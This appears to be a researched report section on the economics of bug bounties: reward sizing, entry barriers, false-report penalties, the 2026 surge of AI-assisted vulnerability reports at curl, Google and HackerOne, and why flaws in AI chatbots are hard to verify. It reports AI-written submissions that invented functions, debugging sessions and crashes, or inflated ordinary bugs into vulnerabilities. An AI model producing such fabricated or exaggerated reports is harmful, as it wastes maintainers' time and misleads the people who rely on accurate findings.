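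Either side can appeal the judge's decision. For $1,000, a committee of seven will reconsider it within a week. For about $15,000 more, the dispute goes to an outside system called the UMA Optimistic Oracle, which also settles disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket. If the $1,000 isn't refundable, appealing over a $10,000 reward gains a reporter money on average when their chance of winning is above 10 per cent. Nobody would pay $1,000 to recover a $100 deposit, so reporters who lose one unfairly would need a free way to contest the decision.

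## How large should the reward be, and what do entry barriers cost?

In most of the examples so far, the reward was $10,000. If the organiser doubles it, more people will find it worthwhile to search, and someone who could sell a flaw for $15,000 may report it instead. But inventing a flaw will also pay better, so the organiser will have to check reports more strictly. Most economic models of bounties include searching and selling but not faked flaws.

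### A race against attackers

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a bounty as a race. A software company first decides when to release its product and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Researchers and attackers then choose how hard to search, and only the first to find a flaw benefits from it. Attackers look only for severe flaws, because minor ones are worth almost nothing to them.

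In the version of the model that Oyama and colleagues use, n expert researchers each put in effort a, and m attackers each put in effort b. If s is the total number of searchers, a particular researcher reaches a severe flaw first with probability

(s − 1)a / (s[(n − 1)a + mb])

The expression in square brackets is the combined effort of that researcher's rivals. A researcher who wins the race gets the reward plus any gain in reputation from a valid report, while an attacker who wins gets the profit from exploiting the flaw. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before.

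A higher reward makes researchers search harder, so attackers find fewer flaws first. Suppose ten researchers face ten attackers with the same costs, an exploit is worth 96, and a valid report is worth 10 in reputation. If the reward rises from 10 to 30, the share of severe flaws that attackers find first falls from about 87 to about 73 per cent. Attackers still find most of them first because an exploit is worth more than twice as much to them as a valid report is to a researcher. The model treats reputation as equivalent to money, so a company whose programme brings prestige can pay less for the same effort.

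Gal-Or and colleagues show that whenever the best rewards are above zero, the company earns more with a bounty than without one. If it runs a private programme, it should invite fewer expert researchers than it expects attackers. A bounty also makes it less valuable to delay the release for more testing, though they warn that this matters in practice only if the company can check reports and deploy fixes quickly. The model assumes that the company receives and pays for only real discoveries, and it doesn't include the cost of checking reports.

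### Paying people not to attack

The race model fixes in advance who is a researcher and who is an attacker. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (2026), a paper in *Management Science*, the size of the reward determines which role some people take. Anyone who finds a flaw reports it if the reward is at least as large as what they could earn by misusing the flaw.

Someone who could make $200,000 from a flaw will attack despite a $10,000 reward. Someone who could make $8,000 would have attacked without a bounty, but now reports the flaw. Someone who could make only $100 may not have bothered to search before, but now does. The organiser therefore gains both from turning attackers into reporters, which the paper calls attack diversion, and from having more people search. Attack diversion can justify a bounty even if outsiders are worse at finding flaws than the organiser's own engineers.

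More participants can nevertheless make the programme less attractive. Suppose an exploited flaw costs the organiser $30,000, and each group's chance of finding it first equals its share of the total search effort. The organiser's engineers put in three units of effort and some would-be attackers put in one in total. Without a bounty, the attackers find the flaw first a quarter of the time, which costs the organiser $7,500 on average. A $10,000 reward persuades them all to report it instead, and the average cost falls to $2,500.

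Now suppose hobbyists hear about the reward and put in another eight units. Outsiders reach the flaw first 75 per cent of the time, and the organiser pays an average of $7,500 in rewards, as much as it was losing without a bounty. The hobbyists don't make the product safer, because the would-be attackers were already reporting what they found. The flaws the hobbyists find are mostly ones that the engineers would have found anyway.

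This example keeps everyone's effort fixed and leaves out attackers whom the reward can't persuade. In the full model, hobbyists always improve security because they make it harder for those attackers to win. Whether hobbyists also save the organiser money depends largely on how good its own engineers are. An organiser with weak engineers gains from a large crowd, but one with strong engineers may gain mainly from diverting attackers, and a crowd of low-skilled searchers can cancel that gain.

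The best reward doesn't always rise with the number of participants. When there are few hobbyists, the organiser may set the reward just high enough to divert would-be attackers. If that takes a large reward, it can become too expensive as more hobbyists arrive, and the organiser should cut it. The reward may rise again if the crowd becomes large enough to be useful in its own right, but in this case it never returns to its earlier peak. An organiser with very capable engineers may eventually do best to offer no reward.

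The paper uses the same reasoning to explain why researchers often complain of low pay. Paying more to one person who might otherwise attack means paying more to everybody. Uber once paid a hacker who was extorting it $100,000, ten times the highest reward in its public programme. An organiser can limit the problem by paying more for work that hobbyists find difficult. Apple's 2019 rules, for example, offered at most half the maximum reward for a basic proof of concept without a working exploit.

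The best reward for society is usually higher than the one the organiser chooses, because the organiser ignores the benefit to the people it pays. But even a much higher reward may not divert the most dangerous attackers. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies that buy exploits tend to offer far more than bounty programmes, often by orders of magnitude, though they want only a narrow range of flaws. Diverting attackers is probably most useful for flaws that have some criminal value but wouldn't interest those companies.

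### What Google got for higher rewards

Wang and colleagues at Google Research studied what happened when Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Google had barely changed the programme's rewards since 2013. They compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, using 957 confirmed flaws reported by 487 people. They removed duplicates and anything found through special grants or events. They also looked at 367 flaws from two Google programmes whose published rewards did not change.

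The table shows the main results. Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. The monthly numbers and payment increase for top-tier flaws are approximate because they come from combining other figures in the paper.

| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Increase in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
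| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 |
| Top tier | 0.3 | 3.3 | 124% | 7.24 |

The total rose by 37 per cent, a small response to nearly tripled payments. The response was much stronger for top-tier flaws, which affect Google's most sensitive services, and for reports that reviewers marked as having exceptional merit.

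It's less certain that the higher rewards caused all of this. Wang and colleagues looked for a sudden jump in July 2024, which would be better evidence than a difference between two averages. They found one for top-tier flaws but not for the total. When they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, the total didn't rise, although the numbers of top-tier and high-merit flaws still did.

The elasticity for top-tier flaws is also very imprecise. Google received only about six in the 18 months before the change, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. Google redrew the categories in its published reward table at the same time, which could have affected how reviewers sorted some flaws. This matters less for high-merit reports, which tripled. Average payments are a noisy measure too, since they rose by 76 per cent even in the two programmes whose published rewards stayed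 the same.

After the reward increase, a small group of unusually productive newcomers arrived and experienced reporters found more of the valuable flaws, but the number of people submitting for the first time hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to money, while people who find a flaw by accident will report it as long as the reward compensates them for their effort.

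The steady number of newcomers is mildly reassuring about fraud, because a rush of people sending false reports would probably have raised that number. But the study counts only confirmed flaws, so it can't show whether each person sent more invalid reports or how much extra triage Google had to do. It also ends in December 2024, before AI-written reports became common. Wang and colleagues saw more newcomers in 2025, but couldn't tell whether the rewards or AI tools had attracted them.

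Extra reports can be expensive. Google's average monthly payments in this programme rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, and it received reports of about 13 more flaws a month. Each additional flaw therefore cost around $11,500, nearly three times the new average payment, because Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported anyway. The flaws reported after the increase were also more valuable, so this comparison makes the increase look worse than it was.

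Older data also show a weak response overall. In 2021, Sridhar and Ng analysed more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programmes, all from before that year. According to Oyama and colleagues, Sridhar and Ng found that supply in the median programme responded little to the size of the bounty, and concluded that researchers care mainly about things other than money. Another explanation, suggested by the Google study, is that most reports concern fairly easy flaws that people would report for less. A low average can then hide a strong response among the few people who find the most serious flaws. Bug hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues ranked money well above reputation, which also casts doubt on the idea that money matters little.

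An organiser can use an elasticity to estimate the best reward. Suppose each valid report is worth V, and a 1 per cent increase in the reward R brings η per cent more of them. If there are no false reports, the organiser gains most when

R = Vη/(1 + η)

If the reward is raised too far, the extra money a scheme pays for reports it would have received anyway outweighs the value of the additional ones. For a report worth $50,000, the optimal reward is about $8,500 using the elasticity for all flaws and about $28,600 using the elasticity for high-merit reports. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the confidence interval for that elasticity gives a range of about $13,000 to $42,000.

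The best reward is lower if some false reports pass the check, because the organiser pays more for those too. If it pays φ false reports for every valid one, and that number stays the same whatever the reward, the formula becomes

R = Vη/(1 + η + φ)

The best reward falls only about $500 from $28,600 if the scheme pays for four false reports per hundred valid ones, but it falls to about $20,000 if the scheme pays for as many false reports as valid ones. If a higher reward attracts more false reports, as it probably does, the best reward is lower still.

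These results support modest rewards for ordinary flaws and much larger ones for exceptional flaws. But a larger gap between the two rewards gives people more reason to exaggerate. If an ordinary flaw pays $8,500, an exceptional one pays $28,600 and the penalty is $2,500, the organiser has to catch 89 per cent of exaggerated reports to deter them all.

### What barriers do to the race

An organiser that receives too many reports can make it harder to take part, for instance by requiring deposits or a good track record. Oyama and colleagues add such a barrier to the race model, along with the cost of triaging reports. They treat every barrier as a cost to researchers, whether it takes money or time. Attackers don't bear this cost because they never submit reports.

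A researcher takes part only if the expected winnings, minus the cost of searching, cover the cost of the barrier. When the barrier's cost rises, some researchers leave. Those who remain have fewer rivals and so expect to win more, and researchers stop leaving once the expected gain matches the new cost.

In the main example, the company faces ten attackers, an exploited flaw costs it 30, and it has set a reward of 20.46. Raising the cost of the barrier by 36 per cent, from 0.1285 to 0.175, cuts the number of researchers from 25.8 to 8.8. The drop is large because researchers in a crowded race were already making very little. Those who stay search 17 per cent harder, but the total effort of all researchers falls by 60 per cent. According to the model's formulas, the share of severe flaws that attackers reach first rises from 58 to 81 per cent.

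The triage cost is the researchers' total effort multiplied by a triage burden, which combines the number of reports per unit of effort with the cost of handling each report. The table breaks down the company's costs when this burden is 0.4.

| Cost to the company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from attacks | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Rewards | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Triage | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Total | 16.8 | 15.7 |

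The higher barrier saves money here, but only because triage is expensive. If triage were free, raising the barrier would increase the company's total cost from 13.1 to 14.3. Raising it saves the company money only when the triage burden is above about 0.211. At that threshold, triage makes up about 13 per cent of the company's total cost before the change.

All this assumes the company keeps its reward at 20.46. If it adjusts the reward, it never gains from the higher barrier in this example. A company that wants fewer researchers can offer them less, which also saves money. With a burden of 0.2, the company responds to the higher barrier by raising its reward from 17.34 to 19.67, but the number of researchers still falls from 15.0 to 6.3 and the total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. Oyama and colleagues find an exception in a variant where the barrier is so low that people take part even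 without a reward. The company then can't reduce their number by paying less, so a higher barrier can help.

A platform may not notice that its entry rule is doing harm, because each remaining researcher wins more often and earns more. The platform's figures for individual success improve while attackers find more of the flaws.

Oyama and colleagues suggest a test that a company can carry out with its own records and an estimate of what an attack would cost. The test assumes the worst case, in which every valid severe report that no longer arrives is a flaw that an attacker finds instead. If a new rule saves $300,000 a year in triage and rewards but five fewer severe reports arrive, the rule has certainly helped as long as an attack costs less than $60,000. If an attack costs more, the rule may still have helped, but the test is inconclusive.

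The main limitation is that the model contains no low-quality reports, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, so all the triage comes from people who are genuinely searching. Real barriers exist mostly to keep out people who send junk, so the model includes the harm barriers do but omits their main benefit. At curl, where valid reports were rare, a barrier could remove most of the triage without losing many real researchers. The model also assumes that a company can reduce the number of reports by paying less, but the recent surge in reports came from AI tools, not higher rewards.

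The exact threshold depends on invented numbers too. Attackers win most races in the main example, but the measured share of disclosed flaws that are exploited is only a few per cent. When Oyama and colleagues lowered the attackers' share of wins to between 5 and 50 per cent, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. In the model, attackers and researchers also look for the same flaws, but Atefi and colleagues found in 2023 that the flaws attackers exploit differ systematically from those bug hunters report. If the two groups rarely look for the same flaws, losing researchers helps attackers less.

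The result is still a good reason to judge a barrier by whom it keeps out. A filter that removed only worthless reports would save the same triage work without losing anyone useful. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reaches a similar conclusion about penalties for invalid and duplicate reports, though it excludes deliberate spam. As in Laszka and colleagues' model, penalties reduce the time outsiders spend searching, which can leave an organiser worse off if it depends on them to find its flaws and can handle bad reports cheaply. Handling reports more efficiently helps the organiser in every case, provided the new system isn't too expensive.

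Some barriers affect attackers. Anti-hacking laws can make well-meant testing risky, so many organisers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* shows that this can backfire if attackers use the promise to excuse their own probing. Amazon requires testers to include account information in their traffic, which helps distinguish them from attackers. This requirement is a small burden for honest testers compared with the serious one it places on anyone who plans to misuse what they find.

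### Rewards and false accusations

Whistleblower schemes pay people for exposing wrongdoing, often by their own employers, and critics have long argued that the money will encourage false accusations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in cases where these exceed $1 million. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) examines how large such rewards should be when courts make mistakes.

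In their model, an employee knows whether the firm has broken the law and decides whether to accuse it. If the court convicts the firm, the employee receives R. If the court acquits it, the employee pays a penalty P for making a false accusation, even if the accusation was true. In the terms used for bounties, a false accusation succeeds with probability 1 − d and a true one fails with probability f. The employee makes true accusations but not false ones when

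(1 − d)/d ≤ P/R < (1 − f)/f

The left side is the odds of winning with a false accusation, and the right side is the odds of winning with a true one. If the court gets 90 per cent of each kind of case right, the penalty can be anything from 11 per cent of the reward to just under nine times the reward. If it gets only 60 per cent right, the penalty has to be between 67 and 150 per cent of the reward. A penalty equal to the reward works whenever the court is wrong less than half the time in each kind of case.

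Demanding stronger evidence makes every accusation harder to win, which lowers both the minimum and maximum workable penalty for a failed accusation. A penalty that was about right before may then deter honest employees from reporting. If the court demands too little evidence, employees accuse the firm whether or not it is guilty. Greater accuracy lowers the minimum penalty and raises the maximum, and is the only change in the model that always helps.

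False accusations also weaken the scheme's effect on firms. Suppose the fine is $100 million and the court is wrong 20 per cent of the time, whether the firm is guilty or innocent. If employees accuse only guilty firms, a guilty firm pays $80 million on average and an honest one pays nothing. If employees accuse every firm, an honest firm pays $20 million on average, so obeying the law saves it only $60 million.

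Rewards seem to bring in true reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in 2010 that employees exposed 41 per cent of corporate frauds in industries where they could earn a reward, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. VoxEU reports that US agencies regard well-run schemes as effective and largely self-financing. False accusations have apparently not been a major problem in US whistleblower schemes, and FREE Policy Briefs mentions only very few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reports. But known cases exclude any lies that courts believed, and US whistleblowers can be prosecuted for perjury if they lie, whereas an anonymous bounty reporter risks much less.

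Buccirossi and colleagues then allow for retaliation by the employer, which hurts a whistleblower whether or not the accusation is true. The reward has to be larger to make up for this, and a larger reward requires a larger penalty for lying.

Honest bounty reporters rarely face retaliation, but the reward has to make up for the time they spend searching. Suppose an honest reporter spends an average of S to find each flaw, and faking one costs nothing. The smallest reward that keeps the honest reporter searching while a penalty deters all fakes is

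R = Sd/(d − f)

and the penalty that goes with it is S(1 − d)/(d − f). The table applies this to the reporter from earlier, who spends $8,500 on each flaw.

| False reports caught (d) | Valid reports rejected (f) | Smallest reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | $8,587 | $87 |
| 90% | 10% | $9,563 | $1,063 |
| 80% | 20% | $11,333 | $2,833 |
| 60% | 40% | $25,500 | $17,000 |

As the check becomes less accurate, the reward and the penalty have to rise, and the penalty rises much faster. Few reporters could pay $17,000, and a bounty organiser can't use the criminal penalties that Buccirossi and colleagues recommend for lying whistleblowers. In the 2021 version of their paper, they conclude that reward schemes aren't viable where courts are inaccurate or penalties for false reports are mild.

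An organiser with an inaccurate check therefore can't solve the problem just by raising the reward. If it can collect only $100 from a reporter and detects 60 per cent of fakes, offering $25,500 instead of $10,000 will keep more honest people searching, but it will also raise the average profit from each fake from $3,940 to $10,140.

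## What happened when false reports became nearly free to write?

Invalid reports were common long before chatbots could write them. Bugcrowd classed 34.5 per cent of the reports it received between 2013 and mid-2015 as invalid, and HackerOne's share was even higher before it introduced the rules described earlier. These figures are out of date because they come from a time when even an invalid report took some effort to produce.

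### curl with a reward and without one

The best-documented case since then is curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. The project opened its bounty in April 2019. About 15 per cent of the reports described real vulnerabilities in 2024, but the share fell below 5 per cent in 2025.

Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include, as an example of the bad reports, a report of a flaw in a function that curl doesn't contain, with a made-up debugging session and a crash that doesn't happen as evidence. Stenberg titled the slide "LIES", though one can't tell from the report whether its sender was lying or just careless.

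In a January post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, Stenberg also complained that many reporters tried to twist whatever they had found into a critical vulnerability. Exaggerated reports take longer to answer than invented ones because they contain something real to argue about. According to TechRadar, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours that month, none of which described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January. Stenberg told the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen that he hoped this would remove some of the incentive to send such reports (*cURL removes bug bounties*).

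The monthly numbers in the table are estimates based on Stenberg's statement in May that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate in 2025 and four to five times the rate in 2024.

| Period | Reward | Where people sent reports | Reports arriving | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | About 7 a month | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 15 a month | Under 5% |
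| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer than before | Not published |
| March to May 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 30 a month | 15–16% |
| July 2026 | No | Nowhere | Almost none | – |
| One week in October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day | Not published |

At first, ending the reward seemed to have worked. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were arriving, though some AI slop had already reached the new inbox. Two weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he said that the flow had dropped substantially. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty, and he suspected that some senders hadn't found the new address.

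The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, because GitHub lacked features the project needed, such as a way to mark reports as invalid and publish them. Reports came back at about double the 2025 rate, but most were good rather than slop, which suggests that the move to GitHub was not the only reason for the quiet February. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the confirmed share at 15 to 16 per cent in April and said that slop was no longer a problem.

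In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg credits the change mainly to better tools, although it looks like strong evidence for removing the reward. He points out that maintainers of many other projects had noticed the same change, and those projects can't all have ended a bounty in February. More than twenty maintainers had answered his informal poll by *Daniel's week* of 11 April, and the projects that eventually confirmed the trend included the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark. According to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, several bounty platforms also date the surge to February, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

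Careless people may have left when the payments stopped, or the same people may have stayed and got better tools. Both probably happened, but within the same few weeks, so curl's maintainers can't separate their effects.

The curl case gives clearer evidence about valid reports. In 2025 curl received about 15 reports a month, of which fewer than one was a confirmed vulnerability. By the spring it was receiving about 30 a month, including nearly five confirmed vulnerabilities, and it paid for none of them. Under the models in the previous section, a reward of zero should have reduced the supply, but those models treat the cost of searching as fixed, and AI tools have cut it. Somebody who spends $8,500 worth of time on each flaw needs to be paid, but credit for a published vulnerability may be enough when finding one takes an evening and a few dollars.

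The number of reports that were not vulnerabilities also rose, from about 14 a month to about 25. Many of these were still useful, since around 43 per cent of curl's reports in 2026 have described ordinary bugs. That leaves roughly a dozen a month that described neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

### When accurate reports are the problem

Accurate reports turned out to take more work than invented ones. An engineer can close an invented report after finding that the function in it doesn't exist. When an accurate report describes a fault in an unlikely combination of options, somebody has to reproduce the fault, decide whether it endangers anyone, write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg says that this work took up almost all his days in May. According to his slides, assessing a report takes anywhere from hours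 to days.

In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the pause would last until 3 August and cover every reporting route, except for customers with paid support contracts. The pause was more drastic than any deposit or entry rule, and Stenberg later called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One report reached his private address, and he ignored it. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried. He doesn't know whether any attacker gained from the pause, but he would be surprised if one had.

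The reports resumed, and about ten arrived every day in the week before *Daniel's week* of 24 October. Even at two hours each, ten reports take a small team twenty hours a day. Since 26 October, curl has therefore asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that attackers can read these reports too, which gives them slightly longer to use a flaw before users receive the fix. He considers that acceptable because over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years have quickly proved to be below high severity.

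None of this involves fraud. In the organiser's sum from the first section, the triage term TC can grow until it outweighs all the other terms, even if m, the number of false reports, is zero.

### Two opposite reasons for closing the door

HackerOne had paused the Internet Bug Bounty by early April 2026. Software companies had funded the programme since 2012 to reward people who found flaws in open-source software, and it had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). The programme attributed the pause to AI helping people find more flaws, not to false reports. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*, it said that "the balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted". The programme had spent 80 per cent of its money on finding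 flaws and 20 per cent on fixing them, a split that made much less sense once maintainers had more flaws than they could repair.

Google gave the opposite reason when, on 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as blaming "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

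Before closing the programme, Google tried a milder remedy. In March it began to demand stronger proof, because many AI-written reports contained hallucinations about how to trigger the flaw, or described bugs that hardly affected security (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026)). GitHub tightened the proof rules for its own bounty in May. Google's new requirement didn't prevent the closure six months later. It may still have kept out some reports, but Google hasn't published how many it received before and after.

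It is tempting to set the two cases side by side. Google's programme paid between $100 and $31,337 and was drowning in invalid reports in October, while curl paid nothing and, as Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that same month, had seen practically no slop since the spring. But "not valid" and "slop" are different things. Anthropic offers open-source projects a free service that scans their code for flaws, and on 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers made of them:

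- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not even bugs
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

In a bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities, 40 of the 45 reports would have been invalid. Yet Stenberg considers them high in quality, though he thinks the submitters were far too eager to call a bug a vulnerability. Some of the reports Google turned away may have been similar, but some were clearly worse, since Google mentions hallucinations.

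Other closures are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* says that Intel has suspended a bounty worth up to $100,000 per flaw, and that experts suspect AI-written reports are the cause. Intel hasn't confirmed this, so the case shouldn't count as evidence.

Most organisers have kept paying but changed the terms. Google raised some rewards for Android flaws and cut some for Chrome flaws, and now prefers a short report with a working demonstration to a long explanation. It expects to pay more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. HackerOne began verifying reporters' identities in the third quarter. In October the developers of Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain, began requiring people to destroy one unit of Solana's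 currency for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if it is a duplicate. This is Cohen's fallback, a non-refundable fee, except that nobody receives the money.

### How much of the flood is real

On 15 September Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic, using the same scanning service, reported a memory error in curl that could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of somebody uploading a file. It was curl's worst flaw for years, and only the third since 2021 that the team had rated high. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities.

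By May, scans with three earlier AI products had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Mythos, the Anthropic model that caused alarm in April, was less useful to curl at first. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers accepted one. Three of the other four described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

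Counts elsewhere are larger. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March and 966 in September, and links the increase to models such as Mythos. Tom's Hardware reports a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release for the Linux kernel. These numbers show that AI finds real flaws, but they are weak evidence about bounties because they include flaws that the organisations' own staff found and leave out every report that didn't lead to a confirmed flaw.

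Payments are a more relevant measure. HackerOne's chief executive says that payouts to researchers rose 26 per cent year on year in the first half of 2026 and accelerated in the third quarter (Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026)). She also says that valid "AI vulnerability reports" rose 222 per cent. These are reports of flaws in AI products, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

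The number of reports seems to be growing faster than that, at least on platforms for blockchain software. Immunefi's submissions rose 136 per cent year on year in the first nine months of 2026. HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. Neither company separates valid reports from the rest in these figures.

Many of the additional reports are duplicates, which take time to recognise. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's main bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen people report the same flaw several days running, and argues that keeping such flaws secret until a fix is ready has become pointless.

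Duplicates also lower the value of the first report. V, the value of a valid report, is based on the assumption that the organiser would not otherwise have learned of the flaw. If three strangers with the same tool will report the same flaw next week, the first report only lets the organiser learn of it a few days sooner, and paying $10,000 for that makes little sense. HackerOne's chief executive expects rewards for routine, medium-severity flaws to fall for much the same reason, while rewards for flaws that take judgement to find may hold steady.

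### What "invalid" means to a reviewer

The largest recent study of rejected reports is the one by Zheng and colleagues, whose test of GPT-5 has already served as an example of a weak check. From 9,942 reports that HackerOne's users had made public, 1,400 of them invalid, they took those about information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in the collection, and sorted the reasons for rejecting them. Their list has fifteen reasons. Twelve come under HackerOne's label "informative", and most of the twelve describe something the reporter saw correctly:

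- a visible file path or version number that helps no attacker
- test credentials that open nothing
- a fault in somebody else's software
- a design choice the organiser made on purpose
- a real weakness that is too slight to act on.

Spam is a single entry, for reports that are irrelevant, incomprehensible or promotional. Fraud isn't on the list at all.

Reviewers' reasons for rejecting reports also seem fairly predictable. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-5 similar past reports and the reasons for rejecting them, the share of invalid reports it caught in this category rose from 29 to 86 per cent. A reporter who had looked through the same published reports could probably have foreseen many of the rejections. Some invalid reports therefore look more like carelessness than honest error, though a newcomer may not know that the published reports exist.

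The list covers one type of flaw, and it describes rejections in general. It includes reports from before AI could write them, such as the recycled 2018 demonstration mentioned in the first section. The collection is also unrepresentative. Its share of invalid reports is far below the platforms' own historical figures, presumably because people prefer to publish successes rather than rejections.

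The label also depends on more than the report. Zheng and colleagues' evidence that reviewers favour reporters with high reputations includes 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60 per cent of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25 per cent. This may be favouritism, but the examples leave room for doubt. In one pair, both reporters said that an attacker could load the target's website invisibly inside another page and trick visitors into clicking on it. The established reporter's target fixed the problem. The newcomer's target, a different organisation, replied that such a click on its site could do no harm, which may well have been true.

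Organisers also change what the labels mean. Curl has raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability this year, so some findings that it now calls bugs would have counted as vulnerabilities in 2025. Under its October policy, curl labels a low- or medium-severity flaw reported on HackerOne "informative" and asks the reporter to file it again on GitHub. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to count "informative" reports as invalid. Anyone who later counts curl's HackerOne reports that way will record real vulnerabilities as invalid.

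The platforms' totals are also hard to interpret because tools, rewards and rules all changed in the same year. HackerOne received 22 per cent more reports in the third quarter than in the second, even though it was introducing identity checks and had begun to close obvious spam automatically. Without the identity checks, the increase might have been far larger or about the same, and there is no control group to show which.

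Successful fraud isn't counted as fraud in any of these figures, because the organiser has recorded it as a valid report. An organiser can't tell how many false reports it missed from the number it caught. Suppose it catches 90 in a month. If its detection rate is 90 per cent, people sent 100 false reports and it paid for 10. If the rate is 60 per cent, they sent 150 and it paid for 60. HackerOne's 26 per cent rise in payouts includes any payments for false reports that went undetected.

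## Why are AI vulnerabilities hard to verify?

A report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice takes longer to verify than a report that a certain file crashes a program. The same prompt may get a different answer next time, the company may have changed the model since the report arrived, and somebody has to decide whether the answer is dangerous. To check a reported crash, a triager can open the file in the same version of the program. One attempt is usually enough, and software can often run the check. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's engineers already use the company's own models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes.

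### Why one attempt isn't enough

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear video. When an attempt fails, they can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens only about once in a hundred attempts. If it is that rare, someone who tries 100 times still has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 attempts to cut that chance to 5 per cent. Making more attempts lowers the false-rejection rate f but raises the triage cost C.

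Models also change. According to Google, closely related models can respond differently to the same query, and a flaw can disappear and come back as a model's training changes. An honest reporter may therefore describe a flaw that no longer occurs when the triager tests for it, which again raises f.

Triagers could avoid some of these false rejections by testing the exact version that the reporter used, but reports often don't identify it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers need to know the model, its version, where the reporter was, and whether they reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms have a field for only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks for the conversation's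 ID, which a reporter can get by typing a short command. Microsoft can presumably use the ID to look up the original exchange, which would also guard against edited transcripts.

Competent judges can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, because harm can depend on context. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a bounty whose judges found that an answer's harmfulness sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information. Some content, such as certain pictures of religious figures, is also illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. A strict judge will reject more valid reports, and a lenient one will accept more false ones, which lowers d.

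An answer about a dangerous substance may also be fluent but wrong, and only someone who knows the subject can tell. If an expert charges $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes per answer, judging one answer costs $50 and judging the answers from 20 runs costs $1,000. By comparison, triaging a whole report costs $300 in the first section's example.

Sometimes the triager can't look at the evidence. Possessing sexual images of children may be a crime even if a model generated them, so a reporter can't safely send proof. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 systems they reviewed gave guidance about this.

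### A replay test

An organiser can deal with the randomness by replaying an attack, which means running it many times and counting the successes. Replay shows whether the attack works but not how the reporter obtained it, so an AI bounty needs a second check for that.

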